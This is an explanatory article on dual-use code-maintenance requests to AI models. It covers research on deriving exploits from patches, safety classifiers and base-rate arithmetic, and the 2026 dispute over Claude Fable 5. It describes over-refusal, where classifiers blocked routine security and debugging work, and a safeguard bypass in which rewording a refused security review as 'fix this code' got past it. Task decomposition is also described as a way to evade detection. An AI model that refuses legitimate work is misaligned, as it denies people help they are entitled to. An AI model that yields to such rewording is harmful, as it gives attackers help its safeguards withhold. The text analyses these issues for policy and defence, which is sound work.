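# Dual-use requests disguised as routine maintenance tasks: how AI models should handle debugging, refactoring and code fixes that can serve an attack

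## Why a request to fix code can also help an attacker

Software maintenance includes debugging existing code (finding the causes of errors), refactoring it (reorganising it without changing what it does), porting it to another language or system, testing it, updating it and fixing it. Programmers now give much of this work to AI models, which answer in a chat window or act as agents that read files, run commands and edit code with little supervision. A maintenance request is any request to a model for this kind of help.

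Most requests to fix code have nothing to do with security. Some concern a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A request is dual-use when its answer can help with an attack as well as with defence or ordinary work.

Suppose a developer gives a model the login code of a web shop and asks it to find and fix any security flaws. The answer would help the shop, but it would also help a thief with a stolen copy of the code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses nearly the same example to explain the term "dual use". Scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities is ordinary defence, but in the wrong hands it can be the step before an attack. Similarly, an administrator might ask for help with a broken script that checks which machines on a network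 accept connections. Administrators run such scripts to keep an inventory, but intruders also use them to look for a way in. In June 2026, a dispute over requests to find and fix flaws took Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5, out of service for more than two weeks.

### What repair and attack have in common

To fix a flaw, a programmer must first work out which lines are at fault, what input reaches them, and what goes wrong when it does. An attacker needs the same facts to exploit the flaw. The finished fix also reveals much of what the programmer learned.

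Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that once a vendor publishes a security update, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, see what changed and work back to the flaw. To measure how much models speed this up, they took 18 published patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, removed the maintainers' own tests, and asked six models for a proof of concept, a small input that triggers the flaw. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced one for 14 of the 18 patches, the first in about 12 minutes. Firefox users waited a median of 19 days for the release containing the fix.

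Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long recognized that a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. A form in its *Security Bug Approval Process* asks developers how easily someone could deduce the security issue from the patch, and whether comments or tests draw attention to it. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* tells developers to keep the nature of the flaw out of their commit messages, the short notes that accompany each change. If they must use the public test servers, it suggests that they fold the patch into unrelated work or present it as something else, such as a performance improvement. Honest defenders sometimes disguise security work as routine maintenance, so a mismatch between a change and its description is weak evidence of bad intent.

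The test that accompanies a fix reveals even more than the fix. It has to trigger the flaw, failing on the old code and passing on the new, so it also proves that the flaw was real. Xiao and colleagues graded their proofs of concept the same way, counting an input only if it crashed the unpatched version and left the patched one running. Mozilla's developers used to withhold such tests whenever they published a patch. Mozilla now considers this often not worth the effort, because AI tools can work out most flaws from the patch alone. It still withholds tests for flaws that are unusually hard to identify or trigger, until at least four weeks after the fixed release goes live. Because AI tools can do so much from the patch, any single test provides less uplift, meaning it adds less to what an attacker can already do with other tools.

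Defenders need these tests because a patch can pass every existing test and still leave the vulnerability open (*VulnRepairEval*, 2025). One incomplete fix to PyYAML, a widely used Python library, later let attackers run their own code. *P2Patch* (Tayebi, 2026) makes the attack part of the repair. One AI agent writes an input that proves the flaw exists, a second agent repairs the program, and the first then attacks the repaired version. Across 101 publicly catalogued flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacking agent found a different exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one. On separate checks of whether the fix had closed the flaw, the method scored 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for a single repair pass with Anthropic's coding tool. A model that refused to write anything that could trigger a flaw would probably write worse patches.

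Requests still differ in how much they help an attacker. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is reachable, while a working exploit gives the attacker control. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches, not 14. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for refusals in security work, therefore treats security analysis, proofs of concept and exploits as separate kinds of request. Ordinary maintenance often requires analysis, sometimes a proof of concept, and rarely a working exploit.

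### Three situations that look alike

The most familiar case is a defender repairing their own code, but code rarely shows who is entitled to work on it. Volunteers fix open-source programs they don't own, contractors fix their clients' systems, and a stolen codebase looks like any other. Authorisation separates the defender from the thief, and the model usually has only the user's word for it.

A person may also ask a model to fix code whose purpose is harmful. For example, ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, might crash on long file names. The bug is ordinary and fixing it might take no security knowledge, but the fix makes the ransomware work. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use of Fable 5 and debugging malware as a prohibited one. A model that reads enough of the code can often tell what the program is for, but a user can hide that purpose by showing the model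 only one function.

A model has less evidence of harm when someone uses task decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless and asking for them separately. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 guide to refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a port scanner, which amounts to a script that lists things and some code that connects to a port. Neither piece is suspicious, even on a closer reading. The evidence is in the combination, and the user may have spread the pieces over several conversations or accounts.

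### Where the decision is made

The model makes the first decision about whether to help. Developers train it to help with some requests and decline others, and its response can depend on the whole conversation, including the reasons a user gives.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety classifiers around the model as smaller automated AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or outputs. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A classifier that it added during the June dispute also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including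 files and web search results. A programmer can therefore trigger one with a file that somebody else wrote.

Monitoring works over a longer span. Analysts and automated systems review past use for patterns of misuse. In stateful monitoring, they judge a request together with earlier requests, sessions or accounts, which offers the best chance of noticing a task that someone has split across conversations. However, a pattern may emerge only after the user has most of the pieces.

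Under verified access, a company checks who a user is and what work they do before relaxing its safeguards for them, as in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. These checks help establish who is asking, which a conversation alone cannot do, but an attacker can still gain access to a verified account.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, concludes from this layering that Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defence. This argument holds only to the extent that the other layers catch what the model lets through, and a split task can get past several of them for the same reason.

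### The possible responses

Irregular argues that a provider has more choices than yes or no. It can allow a request, allow it and monitor the user, allow it after verification, refuse and monitor, or simply refuse. Within the conversation, the user meets one of these:

- The model helps in full, as it should with the great majority of maintenance requests.
- It helps in part. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec that governs its models, writes of "refusal or safe completion" for certain categories of instruction. A safe completion gives as much help as is safe, for example a repaired function and a general account of the flaw without code that triggers it. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to be open about any part it leaves out. That matters a good deal in maintenance, where a silent half-repair could go into use as a whole one.
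- It asks who owns the code or what the change is for. Honest users can answer easily, but so can liars. The constitution nonetheless gives unverified reasons some weight: they make one reading of a request more or less likely, and a user who lies takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. It also counts needless questions as a fault.
- The system falls back to a weaker model. When classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and a notice tells the user about the switch. The user loses the stronger model's extra ability and keeps ordinary help.
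- The model or a classifier refuses. If the request was legitimate, this is over-refusal, or a false positive when a classifier is responsible. The flaw may then stay open for longer, which is one reason why the constitution says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

### Why one request says little about intent

Choosing among these responses seems to require intent inference, which means estimating what the user plans to do with the answer. How well that can work depends heavily on how rare attackers are. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

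| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flags are right, or about 9%. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, gives the general formula for this share, which statisticians call precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R \, r}{R \, r + F \, (1 - r)}$$

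Here *R* is the share of malicious cases that the classifier catches, *F* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and *r* is the base rate, the share of all cases that are malicious. In the example *r* is 0.001, so harmless cases outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. Raising *R* from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. For even half the flags to be right, *F* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

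Real detectors can do much worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a different problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector in the paper scored well on a standard measure, ranking a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless run about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the base rate in the example above, its calculated precision was 0.4%, or one correct alert in 250.

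The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the "hard negatives", the harmless cases that are most difficult to tell from attacks. Security maintenance probably involves many such cases. The example's uniform 1% error rate therefore makes the classifier look better than it should, and the errors would probably fall most often on people who fix vulnerabilities professionally.

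In the example, a flag still raises the chance of malice from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. That may justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence that a particular person is an attacker, and refusing every flagged request would turn away about ten honest users for each malicious one. Whether to refuse anyway depends on what the answer could do. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) also argues against relying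 on intent alone, and proposes that providers weigh the technical substance of a request.

Inferring intent more accurately requires evidence from outside the request. If a second check had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, it would flag about 98 of the 99 malicious requests again and only about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so roughly 91% of the requests flagged by both would be malicious. Two classifiers given the same text will be much less accurate than this, because the same wording tends to mislead both. An account's history or a verified employer is more likely to provide independent evidence.

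## The "fix this code" dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, while Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities for attacks. Within three days the US government had decided that the safeguards had a serious gap, which a maintenance request had exposed.

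### From release to withdrawal and back

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said it had also told officials about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

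Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its cloud computing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past the model's safeguards within days of the launch, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Accounts of Amazon's role conflict. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

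On Friday 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, government officials called the company at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

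Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to point out that the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A congressional letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis for the order. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

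Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company came to show it had already solved the problem, but that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, found its changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

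### What the Amazon researchers tested

Most of what is public about the test comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the Amazon report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she opposed the order, but she is well qualified to judge the work, and Anthropic's later account agrees with hers on most points.

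Moussouris wrote that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a model from Opus, an older Claude line, open-source programs with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined to "review the code for security issues", but it complied when the researchers changed the request to "fix this code". The researchers then took several more manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches. The report discusses no new vulnerabilities in real code, Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

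Anthropic added on 30 June that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability, a detail its first statement had left out. This may well be the same kind of output as a script for testing patches, although it sounds more serious. A test for a security fix has to trigger the flaw, and Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that someone could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, thought the model's ability to write such code was what had alarmed the White House. He explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that a proof of concept can serve as a blueprint for an intruder but also helps a security team understand what it has to protect.

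The two sides therefore agree that Fable 5 refused one wording of the request and accepted another, and that the second gave the researchers much of what the first would have. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same request to find flaws.

### What other models could do

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, most of them less capable than Fable 5. Many could find the vulnerabilities in the report, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic lists produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The other five were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

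Fable 5 therefore provided almost no uplift for the flaws in the report. An attacker could have got the same results from several other companies, including one that US export controls do not reach. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product during the dispute, but the result is credible. The security professionals who wrote to the government in Fable 5's defence also said that other models could do the same work.

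The comparison proves less about harder code, because a test that every model passes doesn't show which models are stronger. Anthropic itself called the flaws relatively simple, and the models' training data may have included the publicly catalogued ones and their fixes. Models do differ on difficult flaws, as they did in the Firefox experiment by Xiao and colleagues. If "fix this code" worked equally well on a difficult flaw that nobody had yet found, Fable 5 might give an attacker help that GPT-5.5 could not.

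In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to settle this. Testers would take valuable, unpatched real-world code containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit the code, some using Fable 5 with the reported technique and others using the two weaker models. If Fable 5 gave no advantage, the bypass would not matter much. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results.

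### The case for the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and so could hardly call a way around the guardrails on such a weapon minor.

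This argument is better than its critics allowed. Its main concern is that the safeguards can be bypassed, and what the researchers obtained by doing so is secondary. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards may give a user access to Mythos, whereas bypassing GPT-5.5's gives access only to GPT-5.5. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. If that is right, it matters little that weaker models could handle the researchers' examples. Mowshowitz compares the argument to worrying about a bear that has left its cage and eaten only a couple of flowers, though he rejects the argument in this case.

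However, the argument assumes that the same rewording would also work for dangerous tasks, such as building a complete attack. The public evidence covers only repair, tests and one demonstration. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

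Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that there would have been no order if it had fixed the problem or paused access. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the jailbreak claim nonsense, thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued. News outlets also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak, and Nolan notes that the evidence for it was unclear.

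Amazon never argued its case in public. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Its conduct is still easy to defend. Its researchers made a useful finding, that a safeguard depended on how the user worded a request, and the company told the developer before it told the government. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also stressed to Bessent that the cyber abilities of all leading models concerned him. That warning does not justify an order against only one company.

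The order is poor evidence of how serious the bypass was, because the government and Anthropic were already in dispute. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some restrictions on exporting frontier models might be justified, but in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* he questioned the motive for this one and asked for a process with clear rules.

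### The case against it

Anthropic mainly objected to the standard that the order implied. If one narrow bypass justified a recall, it wrote on 12 June, no developer of leading models could release anything new, because it thinks no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its own approach was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. For this reason it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy it says has hurt it with customers. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

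Moussouris went further and denied that there had been any bypass. She argued that defenders need a model that will repair a file, explain each repair and write tests for the result. She considers this cycle of finding, fixing and testing the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security. She wrote for Luta Security that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repair. According to the technology news site The Decoder, she called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting".

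She also had a precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, which added controls on "intrusion software" in 2013. The wording was so broad that it also covered defenders who disclosed vulnerabilities or worked together to respond to an attack in progress. Moussouris served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them. She believes controls on AI models would also hamper defenders, because those who obey the law would wait for permission while attackers could use foreign and openly available models.

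The *P2Patch* results support her on the value of testing. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a short post that borrows her title, the software developer Willison (2026) argues more simply that coding models exist to fix bugs, and that the bugs that create security holes are the most important.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June and about 100 a day later, including people at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. Most of them had not seen the Amazon report. They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, and that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good.

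According to Kahn, the signatories wrote that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They meant that withdrawing Fable 5 would achieve nothing, but someone worried about such exploits could conclude that the government should restrict more models. The argument also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 surpasses every other model at this work. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards on Fable 5 matter more than the signatories suggested.

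### Was it a failure of safeguards?

If Anthropic meant the safeguards to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities on request, they failed. They blocked the request whose purpose was explicit but allowed a vaguer one that led to the same flaws. Anthropic comes close to admitting this by calling the behaviour a borderline case within its safety margin and classing the jailbreaks reported so far as minor. Moussouris is wrong to say that nothing got past a guardrail, because the researchers used the vaguer request to get around one.

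If the safeguards were meant to keep Mythos's attack abilities from the public, nothing published suggests they failed. The researchers obtained repairs, tests and one demonstration, which much weaker models could reproduce. They also had to do several steps manually, which is the kind of work Mythos can do by itself.

Fable 5's first answer, refusing a security review, was arguably the worse mistake, because developers who want a review will usually ask for one. It then helped when the user no longer mentioned security. A safeguard that reacts to the word "security" mostly stops people who say openly what they are doing, since an attacker can leave the word out without losing anything. It also gives everyone else a reason to say less, which leaves the model and any later reviewer with less evidence about intent.

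A model could hardly have distinguished the Amazon researchers from ordinary developers by their second request. People constantly send "fix this code" and similar requests, and nearly all of them want working code, so the base-rate problem is at its worst here. The model also could not have quietly repaired only the ordinary bugs without misleading the user, who would have assumed the code was sound.

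On the public evidence, complying with "fix this code" was the right response. The government could still fairly ask what the same request would yield on harder code, and Anthropic did not answer that question with its comparison. That was a reason to run an experiment like the one Mowshowitz proposed, but it did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone first, because the known examples gave attackers nothing new.

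### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic ended the dispute by blocking the technique anyway. It worked with the government to train a safety classifier that blocks the behaviour in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, although the earlier safeguards had the gap that led CAISI's own department to force the model offline.

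The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in the report, so it does not show how well the classifier handles requests that achieve the same thing in other ways. It also does not cover false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that there are more of these in routine coding and debugging but did not publish how many more, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest users the classifier stops for each attacker.

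Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduced the exploit demonstration. For the flaws in the Amazon report, an attacker blocked by the new classifier could therefore get the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier can reduce risk only for harder flaws, where Fable 5 is the stronger model, but those are also the flaws where defenders would most want Fable 5's help.

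Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published after the model's return, she wrote that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have no better option when the classifier sends their requests to a weaker model. She recalled that Anthropic's researchers had once judged an early classifier impractical because it refused too many harmless queries and needed too much computing power. She also expected other US developers to tighten their safeguards to avoid similar orders. She wanted Anthropic to remove only the guardrails most likely to stop defenders and drive up computing costs.

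Her forecast about the downside was right, at least in direction, since Anthropic reports the same effect. It is harder to say how large the effect is and whether it will last. Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifier, and its record in biology suggests that it can cut false positives after a launch. It changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a drop of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks. That update did not change the cybersecurity classifiers. For those, Anthropic has published four categories of use and a scale for jailbreak severity, so developers can at least see where it intends to draw the line between debugging and malware work.

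## Anthropic's published line between debugging and malware work

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. During the June dispute, the company and the government had no common way to describe how serious a bypass was. The list gives programmers a rough idea of how the system will treat a maintenance request.

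### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic trains the classifiers to separate four kinds of work, mainly by how much each offers attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or can do very great harm | Ransomware, evading security software, debugging malware | Block |
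| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do it daily, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Usually serves defence | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, responding to incidents | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

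The classifiers should block both prohibited and high-risk requests, but for different reasons. They should block prohibited requests no matter who is asking. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading detection, but blocks them because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks. Whether high-risk work is acceptable depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A penetration tester, whom a client pays to break into its systems, does much the same things as a criminal. The classifier cannot verify the tester's authorisation, so Fable 5 refuses both, and the tester has to apply to the Cyber Verification Program for access on another model.

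Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover some doubtful maintenance work, such as fixing code for cheating in games, scraping websites or bypassing CAPTCHAs, although separate classifiers cover some neighbouring topics. The rules therefore do not class a request to repair a broken scraper as either benign or prohibited.

### Why the verb does not settle the category

Anthropic lists "debugging" as benign without qualification, but its prohibited list includes "malware development, improvement, modification, or debugging". Whether other maintenance tasks are benign also depends on whether the code is malware. Translating code into a more secure language is benign, but porting a worm to another operating system would count as modifying malware. Debugging an exploit for an authorised test would presumably count as exploit development, which is high-risk.

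The kind of help requested still matters a little when the code is malicious. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but making it work better is prohibited. An analyst can ask what a piece of ransomware does, but asking for a damaged sample to be repaired would probably be prohibited, even if the analyst needs it to run in order to study it.

A classifier therefore has to determine what the code is for, and the words "debug this" don't help. Individual features of the code don't help much either. A backup program encrypts files and copies them to another machine, as ransomware may, and a remote support tool lets someone control a computer from a distance, as spyware may. A ransom note or a routine that disables security software is much better evidence of malware. The answer often depends on whether the computer's owner agreed to what the program does, which the code may not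 show.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes classifiers that screen conversations in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe checks all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which assesses the conversation. The system uses both results to decide whether to block it. The activations probably contain some of the model's analysis of the code, so the probe need not rely on the user's description of it.

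Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks when it trained these classifiers because it considers such tasks the main route to widespread abuse. An agent on a long task may read a whole project, which provides more evidence of purpose but also more chances for error. For example, a malware sample in an analyst's folder could trigger a block during a benign task.

At launch, the classifiers often seemed to react to the topic. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, said Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that even "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Two people's experiences don't show how common the problem was, but secure coding is the first item on the benign list that Anthropic published a few weeks later.

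### A rule that depends on other models

Anthropic classifies vulnerability finding by whether other widely available models or tools can find the same flaw. If they can, it considers the work low-risk, because attackers gain nothing from Fable 5 and defenders can fix the flaw. If they cannot, it calls the work "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and aims to block it, because Fable 5 might give an attacker something nobody else could supply. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation in either case.

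This makes sense as a policy, but it would be hard to apply with a classifier. No one can tell how hard a flaw is to find before it has been found. Someone who sends a file with the words "fix this code" might be asking for a benign repair, a low-risk search or a high-uplift discovery, depending on what is in the file. Checking the model's output as well as the request helps, but the correct classification would still depend on what every rival model could have done with the same file. That changes with each new release, so a discovery that is prohibited now might be acceptable a few months later.

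### How the safety margin works

Anthropic responded to this kind of uncertainty by blocking more requests than it wanted to. Suppose a classifier scores every request for how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. If the threshold sits exactly where harmful requests begin, some of them will score slightly too low and get through. Lowering the threshold catches more of these, but it also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin.

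A wide margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score only slightly will get a request in the margin past the classifier, but not a plainly dangerous one. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor. It distinguishes them from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which reach past the margin to one dangerous behaviour.

Widening the margin quickly increases the number of harmless requests stopped, because harmless requests are so much more common than malicious ones. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Suppose a wider margin raises the catch rate to 99.9% and the false-flag rate to 5%. On average, the classifier now stops 0.9 more malicious requests and 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 4,400 harmless requests for each additional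 malicious one.

A simple cost comparison shows when this is worth doing. Blocking an additional band of requests is worthwhile if

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

where *p* is the share of requests in the band that are malicious, *H* is the harm from answering a malicious one, and *C* is the cost of blocking a harmless one. In the example, *H* would have to be about 4,400 times *C*. That might be true of help with an attack on a hospital network. It would not be true of a bug that any free tool can find.

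Fable 5's greater ability raises *H* for difficult tasks, which favours a wider margin. The fallback to Opus 4.8 lowers *C* because an honest user still gets an answer. An attacker gets one too, so *H* should include only the harm Fable 5 would add to what Opus 4.8 can already do.

Anthropic explained in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards, but it still considered the safeguards stricter than ideal. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A more precise classifier could have given the same protection with a narrower margin, so part of the inconvenience to honest users came from launching in June instead of later.

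### The fallback and the 5% figure

According to Anthropic's help page, when a request in one of its apps falls back to Opus 4.8, the user sees a notice and a label on the new answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus. The user can switch back to Fable 5, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

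Developers who connect their own software to the model have to set up the fallback in advance. Otherwise their program receives only a signal that the model has stopped, which could leave an unattended maintenance job half done.

An honest programmer learns from the notice that a weaker model wrote the patch and can check it more carefully. But an attacker can also use the notice to learn which requests the classifier catches. Anthropic accounts for this in its robustness test, where a simulated attacker sees every block, can go back and try something else, and has up to 400 calls to the model.

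At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is a poor measure of false positives because it counts every session in which the safeguards triggered, whether or not the request was harmful. It also combines cybersecurity with biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), and it predates the classifier that Anthropic added during the June dispute.

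The average also hides which users are most affected. If 3% of sessions involved security work and every one of them fell back, the overall figure could still be below 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model scored 74.92% overall on one set of tests when refusals were counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a group of graduate-level science questions within that set, counting refusals this way lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. Those questions aren't maintenance requests, but security teams could see a similar concentration of blocks in their work.

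Anthropic also defines a false positive narrowly, as a block on a use that the classifier is not meant to block. If Fable 5 turns away a licensed penetration tester, the block is correct under that definition, but anyone measuring over-refusal would count it as an error because the work was legitimate.

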